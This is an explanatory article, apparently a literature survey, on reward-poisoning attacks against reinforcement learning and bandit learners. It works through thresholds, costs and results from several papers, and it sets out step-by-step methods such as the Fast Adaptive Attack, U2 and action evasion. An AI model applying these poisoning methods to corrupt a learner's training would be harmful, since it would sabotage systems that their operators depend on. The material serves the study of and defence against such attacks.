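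This is a guarantee of safety below 3.53, and it doesn't mean that an attack of that size would work. (Solving the equations for this reservoir gives about 17.7 as the smallest cap that allows a successful attack.)

Huang and Zhu also show that protecting the rewards in one state doesn't always protect the learner's behavior there, because an attacker may be able to change it by falsifying costs in other states. In the reservoir example, an attacker who falsifies costs only at the full level can make the learner shut the valve when the reservoir is full and open it at both lower levels, whatever the true costs at those lower levels are. The attacker sets extremely high costs for both actions at the full level, so the learner opens the valve at lower levels to keep the water from rising. The attacker sets the cost of opening the valve at the full level even higher, so the learner shuts it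 there. This doesn't work in every task, but Huang and Zhu give a test for whether it will, which depends only on the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the target policy.

### Why penalties are cheaper than bonuses

The attacker can make the target policy look best by raising its rewards, lowering those of the alternatives, or both. Which method requires the least tampering depends on whether the attacker's changes are counted once or at every step.

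On the chain, with a margin of 0.1, these two attacks both make the learner move left in every state:

| | Spread attack | Penalties only |
|---|---|---|
| Change to each left move | +0.191 | 0 |
| Change to each right move from states 1 to 3 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Change to the final move into the goal | −0.191 | −2.1 |
| Largest single change | 0.191 | 2.1 |
| Cost per step once the learner always moves left | 0.191 | 0 |

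The spread attack has the smallest possible peak change to the rewards. This change can be small because a bonus on moving left repeats at every later step, which multiplies its effect on the return by ten at γ = 0.9. But the attacker has to add that bonus every time the learner hits the wall. The penalty attack needs one change that is eleven times larger, but it alters no rewards while the learner follows the target policy.

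An attacker who edits a data set once does not have to plan for future steps. So in one of Ma and colleagues' navigation tasks, the smallest successful change to the rewards raises those along the target path and lowers those along the original one. For a learner that trains online, Rakhsha and colleagues require the attacker to leave the rewards of the target actions unchanged. The best attack is then to subtract χ(s, a) from the reward of every other action a in state s.

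They tested both kinds of attack on a small simulated task with four states. The largest single change could be much smaller in the unrestricted attack. Against an online learner, however, the penalty attack made less total alteration. Its average alteration per step shrank toward zero, while the unrestricted attack's total alteration grew in proportion to training time.

The same thing happens in the two-action task from the previous section, where a good action G gives a reward of 1 and a bad action B gives 0. Suppose a learner has settled on B but still takes G on 5% of steps. Adding 1.1 to B's reward changes rewards by an average of 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045 per step, while subtracting 1.1 from G's reward changes them by 0.05 × 1.1 = 0.055, which is 19 times less. The total change still grows in proportion to time because this learner never reduces its exploration.

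Many learners do reduce it. Suppose that at step t the learner chooses at random with probability 1/t, and that half of those random choices land on G. Once it prefers B, the attacker's expected total costs are roughly:

| Steps of training | Bonus on B, fixed exploration | Penalty on G, fixed exploration | Penalty on G, shrinking exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,045 | 55 | 4.1 |
| 100,000 | 104,500 | 5,500 | 6.6 |
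| 10,000,000 | 10,450,000 | 550,000 | 9.2 |

In the last column, multiplying the training time by 100 adds only about 2.5 to the cost, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T grows like the logarithm of T.

### Why the cost can grow more slowly than training

Tasks with a single state are called multi-armed bandits, and their actions are called arms, after slot machines. Websites use bandit algorithms to choose which news article or advertisement to show, with the visitor's click as the reward. The standard measure of such an algorithm is its regret, the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best arm. A good algorithm has sublinear regret, meaning its average loss per step goes to zero.

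That property is exactly what the attacker needs. Suppose the attacker has pushed every other arm at least ε below the target arm. Each time the learner picks one of the others, it loses at least ε in observed reward, so the number of such picks cannot exceed its observed regret divided by ε. If each pick costs the attacker at most c, then

total attack cost ≤ c × (observed regret / ε)

In the two-action task, c is 1.1 and ε is 0.1, so the total change to the rewards is at most 11 times the learner's regret on the altered rewards. If that regret grows like log T, the total change grows no faster than log T. Learning faster doesn't protect the learner, because it stops trying the penalized arms sooner. Its regret on the true rewards grows in proportion to time, since it keeps choosing a worse arm.

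Rakhsha and colleagues prove a version of this result for tasks with many states. Their bound on the number of off-target steps also has the regret in the numerator and ε in the denominator, plus a term for the differences in value between states. A larger margin ε makes the learner follow the target policy sooner, but the attacker must then alter the reward more on each step where the learner departs from that policy.

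*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) showed that the attacker doesn't need to know the average reward of each arm. The attacker watches the rewards and, whenever the learner tries a non-target arm, subtracts just enough to bring that arm's observed average below the target's by a safety margin. It never alters the target arm's rewards. The margin allows for the attacker's uncertainty and shrinks as the target arm produces more rewards. In a simulation of an ε-greedy learner whose exploration rate shrinks like 1/t, the learner chose the worse of two arms in 9,994 out of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 rounds without the attack.

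Jun and colleagues also attacked UCB, an algorithm that picks the arm with the highest plausible average and so favors arms it has rarely tried. Over ten million rounds, the learner chose the target arm in all but two, compared with only 156 rounds in which it chose that arm without the attack. Since the attacker leaves the first try of each arm alone, this implies that about one altered reward was enough, though the alteration had to be large. They note that the total change to the rewards jumps near the start and then grows slowly. A small total can therefore include a single very conspicuous change. Their analysis also doesn't limit how much the attacker can subtract from a reward, and they say that applications with bounded or discrete rewards need a new analysis. For example, if a click counts as 1 and no click as 0, the attacker can subtract at most 1.

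Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, extended the result to an attacker who doesn't know which algorithm the learner uses. Their attack works against any bandit algorithm with sublinear regret, and the total change to the rewards again grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. Both papers assume that each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) drops that assumption and shows that an attacker can still force almost every choice, with a total change to the rewards that grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

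All of these attackers see which arm the learner has chosen before deciding how to change the reward. Liu and Shroff point out that other researchers have built robust bandit algorithms against an attacker who must corrupt all the arms before the learner chooses. In one such model, according to Jun and colleagues, the corruption in a round is the largest change to any arm, whether or not the learner picks it. By that measure, the penalty on G in the two-action task would add 1.1 to the total on every step, even after the learner stopped choosing G.

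## How large must the alterations be, and does watching the learner help?

An attacker who can change rewards without limit can install any target policy in a task with finitely many states and actions. Zhang and colleagues cap the size of each perturbation at Δ and compare adaptive attacks with fixed ones, which always apply the same perturbation to the same move.

They derive four thresholds for Δ and calculate them for the five-state chain:

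| Threshold | Value on the chain | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Δ1 | 0.0069 | Below it, the learner ends up with the best policy |
| Δ2 | 0.0069 | Below it, the attacker cannot make the target policy last |
| Δ3 | 0.132 | Above it, a fixed attack works |
| Δ4 | 1 | Above it, a fast adaptive attack works |

The target policy here is to move left into the wall in the left-most state and right everywhere else. The published thresholds are consistent with a final move worth 0.9 in total (1 for reaching the goal minus the usual 0.1 for moving), rather than the 1 in earlier examples.

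### How far a capped attack can push the Q-values

The usual proof that Q-learning converges assumes that the average reward for each move stays the same, but an adaptive attacker can keep changing it. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the attacked learner with two imaginary ones that go through the same states and actions. At every step, one imaginary learner receives r + Δ, the other receives r − Δ, and the attacked learner receives r + δ, which lies between them.

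All three learners start with the same table. Each update adds (1 − α) times the old entry, α times the reward, and αγ times the best entry in the next state. None of these multipliers is negative, so a higher reward and higher old entries can never produce a lower new entry. Therefore, if the attacked learner's entries lie between those of the imaginary learners before an update, they still do afterwards, and by induction they always will.

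The imaginary learners have consistent rewards, so their tables converge if the learning rate shrinks in the standard way and the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. An extra Δ on every step raises a Q-value by

Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ / (1 − γ)

Writing Q* for the Q-values of the best policy under true rewards, the attacked learner's entries must eventually satisfy

Q*(s, a) − Δ/(1 − γ) ≤ Q(s, a) ≤ Q*(s, a) + Δ/(1 − γ)

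At γ = 0.9, every entry in the table eventually stays within 10Δ of its true value, though the entries may never settle. In tasks whose episodes end, the extra rewards stop when the episode does, so the true limits are tighter.

### When the learner is safe

To make a worse action look best, the attacker has to close the gap between its Q-value and that of the best action. At most, the attack can lower the best action's value by Δ/(1 − γ) and raise the other's by the same amount. The ranking therefore survives if the gap is larger than 2Δ/(1 − γ), or equivalently if

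Δ < (1 − γ) × gap / 2

To get Δ1, we put the smallest gap in the whole task into this formula; for Δ2, we use the largest gap that the attacker has to reverse. Below Δ1, every state's ranking stays intact and the learner eventually learns the best policy. Below Δ2, the learner eventually rejects the target in at least one state, although it may still make mistakes elsewhere.

These are the true Q-values on the chain, with γ = 0.9:

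| State, from left to right | Right | Left | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.385 | 0.247 | 0.139 |
| 2 | 0.539 | 0.247 | 0.292 |
| 3 | 0.710 | 0.385 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 0.900 | 0.539 | 0.361 |

The target differs from the best policy only in state 1, which also has the smallest gap, so Δ1 and Δ2 are both 0.1 × 0.1385 / 2 = 0.0069. If the attacker instead wanted the learner to move left in every state, the largest gap to reverse would be 0.361, which would raise Δ2 to 0.018 and leave Δ1 at 0.0069.

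The same formula gives the safety limit of 3.53 that Huang and Zhu calculated for their reservoir. Their analysis covers only consistent false rewards, whereas the newer proof covers every sequence of perturbations within the cap, including those of an attacker who watches the learner. (In 2026, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues took up the question of when poisoning is possible in a broader class of tasks.)

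Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good actions are much better than bad ones, since large gaps raise the thresholds. Multiplying every reward by ten would widen the gaps tenfold, but it would help only if the attacker's cap didn't grow with the rewards.

The guarantee limits the size of the perturbations, but the attacker may alter every reward. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) instead limits the fraction of rewards that the attacker corrupts, and modifies Q-learning to keep the resulting error small.

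### Where a fixed attack is sure to work

Zhang and colleagues find Δ3 by choosing a false Q-table and working backward to the rewards, as in the previous section. In each state the attacker cares about, they raise the true Q-values of the target actions by some amount c and lower those of the other actions by c. This reverses any gap smaller than 2c.

The attacker needs to know how much c can be without breaking the cap. A reward equals the Q-value of the move minus γ times the best Q-value in the next state. The first of these terms changes by at most c. The best value in the next state also changes by at most c, because no entry there moves further than that. The reward therefore changes by at most

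c + γc = (1 + γ)c

Setting c = Δ/(1 + γ) keeps every perturbation within Δ. The attack then reverses the largest gap if 2Δ/(1 + γ) exceeds it, which gives

Δ3 = (1 + γ) × largest gap to reverse / 2

On the chain, this is 1.9 × 0.1385 / 2 = 0.132. With a cap of 0.2, c is 0.105 and the perturbations are:

| Move | Perturbation |
|---|---|
| State 1 into the wall | +0.135 |
| State 1 to state 2 | −0.2 |
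| State 2 to state 1 | −0.075 |
| States 3 and 4, moving left | −0.2 |
| States 2 and 3, moving right | +0.011 |
| State 4 to the goal | +0.105 |

In state 1, the false Q-value is now 0.352 for left and 0.280 for right. The learner still prefers to move right in the other three states.

The two formulas use the same gap, so Δ3 is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times Δ2 for any target policy. This ratio is 19 at γ = 0.9 and 199 at γ = 0.99. The theorems don't determine whether an attack can succeed when the cap is between the two thresholds.

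Part of this range exists because Δ3 is higher than it has to be. Moving all the Q-values by the same amount makes the proof easier but uses more of the cap than necessary. The best fixed attack would add a set amount to the reward for hitting the wall and subtract the same amount from the reward for every move to the right. Because the learner gets the bonus each time it hits the wall, a cap of about 0.103 is enough. Zhang and colleagues note that an attack of the minimum size doesn't get faster when the cap is larger. They expect their construction to be faster in most cases with a large cap and a small learning rate, but they haven't proved it.

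### Why the fixed attack takes so long

Zhang and colleagues ran the fixed attack with Δ = 0.2 against a learner with ε = 0.1. Over 100,000 steps, the learner's table disagreed with the target for an average of 9,430 steps. (All of these averages on the chain come from 1,000 runs.)

Most of that time was probably spent waiting for the learner to reach the left-most state. The learner starts each episode next to the goal, three moves from that state. The target policy is to move right in all the states along the way, and the false rewards reinforce this. Once the learner has learned this policy, it moves left only when exploring, with a probability of 0.05 per step. It usually needs three such moves in a row to reach the left-most state, and the chance of that is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Zhang and colleagues' exact equations for the waiting time give 8,040 steps.

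The attacker cannot alter the rewards for moving left or right in that state until the learner reaches it. Each additional state on the chain multiplies the wait by roughly 19. With six states instead of five, the wait would be about 153,000 steps, longer than the whole experiment.

The general theorem bounds the number of off-target steps by a constant times L⁵, where L is the time the learner needs to try every action in every state. For ε-greedy exploration, L can grow exponentially with the number of states. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that every fixed attack is slow. On the chain, though, the target policy keeps the learner away from the state where it has the most to learn.

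### Leading the learner to the states that matter

An adaptive attacker can temporarily reward the learner for going the wrong way. The Fast Adaptive Attack, which Zhang and colleagues designed for their proof, works as follows:

1. Rank the target states by their distance from the starting state, farthest first.
2. Use false rewards to lead the learner to the farthest target state that still has the wrong preferred action.
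3. When the learner is there, alter its rewards until the target action has the highest Q-value.
4. Repeat with the next state on the list, without undoing the finished ones.

At each step, the attacker calculates what the learner's table would look like after an update with the true reward. If the attacker's target action would then be ahead by at least a small margin, the attacker does nothing. Otherwise, the attacker raises or lowers the reward just enough to put that action ahead. With more than two actions, this can take several visits to the same state, since each update changes only the entry for the action the learner took.

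In the worked example from the first section, an honest update would have set the learner's entry for "right" to 0.375, and its entry for "left" was 0.30. To put "right" 0.01 below "left", the attacker has to lower the new entry by 0.085. With the learning rate of 0.5, this takes a perturbation of −0.085 / 0.5 = −0.17, about a third of the −0.5 used in that example.

On the chain, the attack first makes the learner prefer moving left in every state, which brings it to the wall. The attack then teaches the learner to stay there, and finally restores the preference for moving right in the other states. The order matters because a learner already taught to move right in state 2 would reach the left-most state only by exploring.

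Zhang and colleagues prove that, if the cap never gets in the way, the expected number of off-target steps is at most

k · |S| · |A| · H / (1 − ε) + |A| / (1 − ε) · (|A| / ε)ᵏ · D

Here k is the number of target states, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and H is the maximum episode length. D is the longest travel time between any two states for a learner that heads for its destination but still explores. On a grid, D grows no faster than |S|². If H grows at most linearly with |S|, the bound is then polynomial for any fixed k.

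The guarantee requires few target states because their number, k, is an exponent in the bound. With two actions and ε = 0.1, each extra target multiplies the second term by 20. The bound stays polynomial only if k grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states.

*Adversarial Learning in Sequential Decisionmaking* (Zhang, 2021) charts the same tests with 5 target actions on a six-state chain and 11 on a twelve-state chain, so every state except the goal is a target. The bound would be exponential in the length of such a chain, but the measured time grew only in proportion to the length. One likely reason is that the proof allows for any ordering of the target states, so it doesn't take advantage of teaching the farthest one first.

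### Results at the same cap

With Δ = 1, the Fast Adaptive Attack left the learner off target for an average of 30.4 steps out of 100,000. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find an improved version, which reduced this to about 13. The fixed attack left the learner off target for 9,430 steps, but its cap was only 0.2 instead of 1.

They therefore also compared the methods at equal caps (Δ) of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. To make the comparison fair, they used reinforcement learning to search for the best fixed attack as well. Raising the cap improved the fixed attack only slightly, and it remained slow at every cap. The adaptive attack was much faster at Δ = 1, but it got worse quickly as the cap fell and was no better than the fixed attack at Δ = 0.1.

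Another test used a cap of 2 on chains of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 states. The time the learner spent off target grew roughly exponentially with the number of states under the fixed attack, but only linearly under the adaptive one. So adapting to the learner makes a large difference even when both attacks have the same cap, as long as the cap is high.

Zhang and colleagues say that their theory doesn't cover the range in which the advantage disappears. A possible explanation is the learner's first successful step, which begins next to the goal with a table full of zeros. Moving right has a true reward of 0.9, so at the experiments' learning rate of 0.9, it would raise the entry for "right" to 0.81. To stop "right" from becoming the preferred action, the attacker has to cancel almost all of the reward. This may be why Δ4, which Zhang and colleagues found by simulation, was 1.

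With a cap of 0.1, the entry still rises to at least 0.72, and the learner heads for the goal again. The attacker can't lead the learner to the left-most state and, like a fixed attacker, has to wait for it to explore.

A cap of 1 is large for this task. The true rewards run from −0.1 to 0.9, so the attacker can make the worst reward look like the best one, or the reverse. An attack that works within 30 steps under this cap may be easy to notice. A cap of 0.1, by comparison, equals the penalty for a single move.

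All the attacks had off-target times well below 100,000 steps, even at Δ = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Δ3 is not a tight threshold, and the smaller cap of 0.103 calculated above supports this. But the fixed attack's success at 0.1 is puzzling, because a cap of 0.1 is slightly too small for any consistent set of false rewards to make the target policy best. With enough experience, the learner should go back to moving right. It reaches the left-most state so rarely that 100,000 steps may not have been enough to correct its table. Zhang and colleagues call an attack feasible only if the off-target time stays finite over an endless run, which a finite experiment can't establish.

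### Designing an attack as a control problem

Choosing the perturbations is itself a sequential decision problem, because each one affects what the learner does next and which rewards the attacker can alter later. Zhang and colleagues write it as a second MDP with the attacker as the decision-maker:

- The state is everything the attacker observes at that step, including the learner's whole Q-table.
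- The action is a perturbation between −Δ and Δ.
- The cost measures how far the Q-table is from the target. For each target state, it takes the highest Q-value of any unwanted action, subtracts the highest Q-value of any target action, and adds a small margin. Negative results count as zero.

This cost function replaces the count of off-target steps because it shows the attacker whether a perturbation made progress, even if the table is still wrong.

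The MPI-SWS tutorial uses the control theory terms "open-loop" for attacks that are fixed in advance and "closed-loop" for attacks that adapt to the learner's behavior. An open-loop attack works on any competent learner but can be slow. A closed-loop attack can be much faster, but its false rewards change over time, which might make it easier to detect.

Zhang and colleagues tried to solve the attacker's problem with TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm whose actions can be any number within a range. When trained from scratch, TD3 failed to get the learner to adopt the complete target policy in all four experiments, which used chains of 6 and 12 states and a 10 × 10 grid with two different targets. Zhang and colleagues suspect that TD3 explored too little to discover how to reach all the target states.

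Starting from the Fast Adaptive Attack and letting TD3 learn a correction to each perturbation improved the results. On one grid task, this cut the time needed to install the target from about 1,000 steps to 500. The target actions on this task form a path, and a learner at the start of the path would follow it through the other target states by itself. The Fast Adaptive Attack alone leads the learner first to the farthest target state, which is in the middle of the path. On the other grid task, the farthest target state was also the start of the path, and TD3 barely improved the attack.

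The same approach worked on a neural network in a small test. Zhang and colleagues attacked a trained deep Q-network that balanced a pole on a moving cart and received a reward of 1 for each step the pole stayed up. They tried to make it perform as badly as possible while it continued to train. The attack TD3 found ruined the network's performance much faster than subtracting 1.1 from every reward, which makes each step worth −0.1 and so favors dropping the pole early. To keep the problem manageable, they froze all but the last layer of the network, so this isn't evidence about attacks on a network that can change freely.

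McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, later proved that an attacker can compute the best attack in polynomial time by solving a similar higher-level MDP. Their result covers false states, observations and actions as well as rewards, but it assumes that the victim's policy is fixed. A fixed policy makes the problem far smaller because the attacker doesn't have to track a changing Q-table. It also means that falsified rewards alone can't change what the victim does. The result therefore doesn't give an efficient way to find the best attack on a victim that is still learning.

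### What the speed depends on

The learner in the chain and grid experiments has a constant learning rate of 0.9. The convergence theorems don't cover this case, because they require the squares of the learning rates to have a finite sum. On the chain, the mismatch probably doesn't affect the safety thresholds, because the chain's transitions and true rewards are deterministic, and Q-learning can converge on such a task with a constant learning rate.

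The speed of the adaptive attack, however, depends on the learning rate α, since a perturbation changes a Q-value by only α times its size. Reversing the largest gap on the chain, 0.361, in a single update takes a perturbation of about 0.4 at a learning rate of 0.9 and about 36 at a rate of 0.01. At the lower rate, an attacker with a cap of 1 would have to spread the change over dozens of visits, during which honest updates could undo some of it. Developers often use learning rates much lower than 0.9, so the figures of 30.4 and 13 steps are for an unusually easy victim.

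The speed also depends on white-box access, including a view of the learner's entire Q-table. Someone with that much access to a real system might have easier ways to sabotage it. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses "adaptive" for an attacker with less access, who sees the learner's past states, actions and rewards but doesn't need to read its internal state. The speed results on the chain don't automatically apply to that attacker, who would have to infer from the learner's behavior which way it currently prefers to go.

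## Can an attacker succeed without knowing the task or the algorithm?

An attacker can often succeed without knowing the task or the algorithm. The fast attack on the five-state chain required a model of the task and a view of the learner's whole Q-table, but researchers have since designed attacks that start with neither. These attacks rely on the fact that good learners soon concentrate on whichever actions seem to earn the most reward. For tasks small enough to fit in a table, researchers have proved that this is enough for an attack to succeed. In deep reinforcement learning, the evidence comes from experiments on simulated control tasks, and the results vary a lot between tasks.

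### Exploring through the victims

Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, designed an attack named U2 for unknown learners in an unknown environment. Their attacker faces a series of learners that train on the same task one after another. It sees every state, action and true reward, and can change the rewards. It doesn't know the transition probabilities, the average rewards or the learners' algorithms in advance. (It does need the discount factor, the distribution of starting states and a limit on how noisy the rewards are.)

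The attacker uses the first few learners to gather data. It records each true reward and gives the learner 0 or 1 instead, chosen by a coin flip. Every action now has an average reward of 0.5, but a learner can't find that out without trying them all. If it rarely tried one action, it would see almost the same data whether that action's average reward was slightly above or slightly below 0.5, so it would choose badly in one of those two tasks. An algorithm that does well in every task therefore has to try every action in every state many times.

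An attacker gets more data from a better learner. If an algorithm reliably finds a policy whose return is within α of the best, the guaranteed number of tries is proportional to 1/α², so halving α quadruples it.

From these tries, the attacker estimates the average reward and the transition probabilities of every move, with a margin of error for each. Many possible tasks fit the estimates. For each non-target action, the attacker computes a penalty that makes the target policy best in all of them:

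penalty = highest possible Q-value of the action − lowest possible value of following the target + safety margin

or zero if this is negative. An attacker who knew the task would use the exact values, as in the penalty attack from *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*.

In the two-action task from earlier sections, where G gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, an attacker who can only estimate the rewards needs a larger penalty. With γ = 0.9 and a safety margin of 0.1, an attacker who knows the task and wants the agent to choose B subtracts 1.1 from the reward for G. If the attacker instead has estimates that are correct but have a margin of error of 0.05, the value of always taking B could be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, because an error in the reward for B would repeat at every later step. The highest possible Q-value for G is then 1.05 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the penalty becomes 1.5 +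 0.5 + 0.1 = 2.1. Reducing the margin of error to 0.005 would lower the penalty to 1.2, but it would take about 100 times as much data, because the margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations.

The attacker first chooses m, the most excess penalty it will accept. It explores until the excess is sure to be below m, then applies the penalties to all the remaining learners.

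Rakhsha and colleagues measure the cost of the attack as the average alteration per step, plus a fixed charge λ for each step on which a learner departs from the target policy. For an attacker who knows the task, their bound is

average cost ≤ (largest penalty + λ) × share of off-target steps

For U2, with high probability, it is

average cost ≤ (k / L) × cost of an exploration step + (largest penalty + λ + m) × share of off-target steps

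Here L is the number of learners, and k limits how many of them the attacker uses for exploration. Since k grows only logarithmically with L, the first term becomes negligible when there are many learners. The rest differs from the white-box bound only by m, so with enough learners, not knowing the task adds little to the average cost.

However, the theorem requires α to be less than μ/2.83, where μ is the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state. Without this condition, a learner could ignore a rarely visited state and still come within α of the best return. In a task with 100 states, μ is at most 0.01, so α has to be below 0.0035. The attacker's exploration is also easy to notice, because the first learners receive rewards unrelated to their actions. An attacker who had already watched many unpoisoned learners could skip this phase.

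The case for U2 rests on proofs rather than experiments, and both the estimates and the penalties require a finite list of states. (A black-box attack also exists for tasks with a linear structure.)

### Batches of experience in deep reinforcement learning

A robot's joint angles can take infinitely many values, so an attacker can't estimate the reward for each state separately. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) introduces VA2C-P, an attack that doesn't require these estimates. It targets learners that collect a batch of experience with their current policy and then update the policy on that batch. The attacker intercepts each batch before the update and uses a copy or an estimate of the learner's policy to predict the effect of altering the batch.

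This attacker can alter only a limited number of batches, so it waits for the updates where a small alteration would change the policy most. Sun and colleagues also warn against planning only one step ahead, because steering a learner toward an action with a lower immediate reward can backfire if that action leads to a much more rewarding part of the task.

An attacker can use VA2C-P without prior knowledge of the environment and without seeing the learner's policy. According to Xu and colleagues, however, the attacker still has to know the rule the learner uses to update its policy. The attacker also needs more computing power than the learner.

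### When random perturbations do nothing

In 2022, Xu and colleagues dropped the requirements that the attacker know the task and the algorithm. Their baseline is the naive random attack from earlier sections, which they call the uniform random attack. At every step, it changes the reward by a fixed amount Δ with probability κ.

If a policy's episodes last L steps on average, this attack changes its undiscounted return by κ · Δ · L. The amount depends on the policy only through the length of its episodes. Xu and colleagues prove that the attack is harmless in two situations:

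- Every policy has episodes of the same average length, so every return shifts equally.
- Better policies have longer episodes and the attack adds reward, or better policies have shorter episodes and the attack subtracts it. In both cases, the attack only increases the lead of the better policies.

In CartPole, the pole-balancing task from the previous section, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step until the pole falls. Adding reward at random gives the agent even more reason to prolong episodes. Subtracting reward can do harm, but only if the attacker does it often. If the attacker subtracts 5 from the reward on a fraction κ of steps, the average reward per step is 1 − 5κ, which stays positive until κ reaches one fifth. Below that level, keeping the pole up is still the best policy.

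The lemma assumes that the learner still learns efficiently from the altered rewards, and large random perturbations can make learning harder. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so by the lemma the attack should have no effect. But when the attack altered 1% of rewards, the best score fell from 9,341 to 6,622 for one learning algorithm and from 9,610 to 7,694 for another. Each perturbation was 42, while the gap between the best and worst policies is only about 12 per step. Noise that large can evidently slow a deep learner down even if it favors no policy over another.

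Reversing the sign of randomly chosen rewards is another common test, and it is weak for a similar reason. If the attacker reverses each reward with probability q, the average reward becomes 1 − 2q times the true average. At q = 0.3, each action's average reward shrinks to 0.4 of its true value, but the ranking of policies stays the same as long as episodes have equal lengths. On HalfCheetah, reversing 1% of rewards did about as much damage as the uniform random attack.

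### Penalties built around a random policy

To do better, an attacker has to treat some actions differently from others. Xu and colleagues generate a random policy, which assigns an arbitrary action to each state, and then use it in one of two ways.

**Action evasion** subtracts Δ from the reward whenever the learner's action is close to the random policy's action. The learner learns to avoid that action in every state. "Close" means identical for discrete actions and within a chosen radius for continuous ones.

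**Action inducing** subtracts Δ from the reward whenever the learner's action is far from the random policy's action, so the learner does best by imitating the random policy.

Action evasion rules out very little in each state, but it can still do severe damage if the task has many points where only one action works. Suppose a maze has ten junctions with four directions at each, and only one route leads to the exit. If the attack penalizes one random direction at every junction, the chance that it blocks the route at least once is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. In an open field, the learner can go around any penalized direction and arrive only a little late. Action inducing works in the open field too, because a policy that moves at random is unlikely to reach the exit.

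Like other penalty attacks, action evasion and action inducing change no rewards while the learner keeps to unpenalized actions. Action evasion usually requires less poisoning because it penalizes only one action, while action inducing penalizes all but one. Suppose a learner has four actions and chooses at random on 10% of steps. Once it has settled on an unpenalized action, it takes a penalized one on 2.5% of steps under action evasion and 7.5% under action inducing.

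### How much damage the penalties did

Xu and colleagues tested the attacks on eight standard control tasks. Four have discrete actions (CartPole, LunarLander, MountainCar and Acrobot) and four have continuous ones (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer). The victims learned with dueling DQN or double dueling DQN on the discrete tasks, and with DDPG, TD3, SAC or PPO on the continuous ones. In the main tests, the attacker could alter between 0.5% and 20% of the steps. Each score is the performance of the best policy from any epoch, averaged over ten runs.

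On Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward, TD3 scores about 3,502 and SAC about 3,496 without an attack. Training lasts 600,000 steps. A more detailed set of results for this task includes an even smaller budget of 0.1%:

| Learner | Steps the attacker may alter | Uniform random | Action evasion | Action inducing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0.1% | 3,580 | 3,443 | 3,452 |
| TD3 | 0.5% | 3,524 | 2,845 | 3,072 |
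| TD3 | 1% | 3,482 | 159 | 963 |
| TD3 | 2% | 3,021 | 23 | 1,501 |
| SAC | 0.1% | 3,468 | 3,463 | 3,397 |
| SAC | 0.5% | 3,414 | 3,335 | 3,489 |
| SAC | 1% | 3,355 | 2,220 | 2,224 |
| SAC | 2% | 3,492 | 55 | 2,901 |

With 2% of steps altered, action evasion kept both learners from finding a useful policy, while the random attack hardly affected SAC and reduced TD3's score by about 14%. The damage sets in abruptly, probably because the attack must turn the learner away from the forbidden actions before the budget runs out. If it succeeds, the learner seldom tries those actions again, so the rest of the budget lasts a long time. Otherwise, the remaining rewards are all true and the learner recovers. In MountainCar, Xu and colleagues did observe that learners rarely took penalized actions after the first few epochs.

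The results near the threshold are erratic. For SAC at 1%, the reported spread across runs under action evasion was 1,134, about half the average score. The paper labels these figures variances, but they look like standard deviations. Action inducing did less harm at 2% than at 1% against both learners.

Neither penalty attack was always better. Action evasion did far more damage to DDPG on HalfCheetah, and action inducing did more to dueling DQN on MountainCar. Both attacks failed against dueling DQN on LunarLander. Xu and colleagues suggest that the learner there may not have been efficient enough for their assumptions to hold. If so, it would have kept trying penalized actions until the attacker ran out of budget.

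They also compared action evasion with VA2C-P on Swimmer, using a PPO learner and the code of Sun and colleagues. The measure here was the average reward per episode over the whole of training:

| Attack | Average reward per episode |
|---|---|
| None | 30.07 |
| VA2C-P | 25.49 |
| Action evasion, random policy | 14.75 |
| Action evasion, mediocre policy | 7.08 |
| Action evasion, expert policy | −2.16 |

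The last two rows show how much an attacker gains from knowing the task. An attacker who already has a good policy can penalize the actions that matter, but that requires access to the environment before the attack. Even the random version did more damage than VA2C-P, and it took 136 seconds to compute instead of 7,050. However, the budget was generous, since the typical alteration in a batch could be as large as 1, while the best and worst policies on Swimmer differ by only about 0.12 in reward per step. The results also cover only one task and one algorithm. In a later comparison on Swimmer with PPO, where the targets were policies that always take the same action, Xu and Singh found that their targeted attack was only about as effective as VA2C-P, though about 50 times faster.

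### Steering a deep learner to a chosen policy

Action inducing leads the learner towards a particular policy chosen at random. In *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2025) replace it with a policy the attacker chooses. They call their method the adaptive target attack, although the perturbation depends only on the current state and action and doesn't adapt to the learner's internal state.

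The penalty grows in proportion to the distance between the learner's action and the target action. A simpler attack would penalize every action outside a small neighborhood of the target equally. With continuous actions, a learner might then never find that neighborhood, and the penalty would not show it which way to move. Under the proportional penalty, any move toward the target raises the observed reward. Xu and Singh prove that their attack gives the target policy the largest margin over other policies among attacks that never change the reward by more than Δ times the distance to the target action.

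The following results are from the paper's 2023 preprint. Distance is averaged over all of training and is on a scale from 0 to 1. For Acrobot and CartPole, it is the share of steps off target. The last column shows how much the best and worst policies differ per step, based on estimates by Xu and colleagues.

| Task and target | Learner | Distance, no attack | Distance, attack | Average alteration per step | Best minus worst |
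|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, random | Double dueling DQN | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| Acrobot, expert | Double dueling DQN | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
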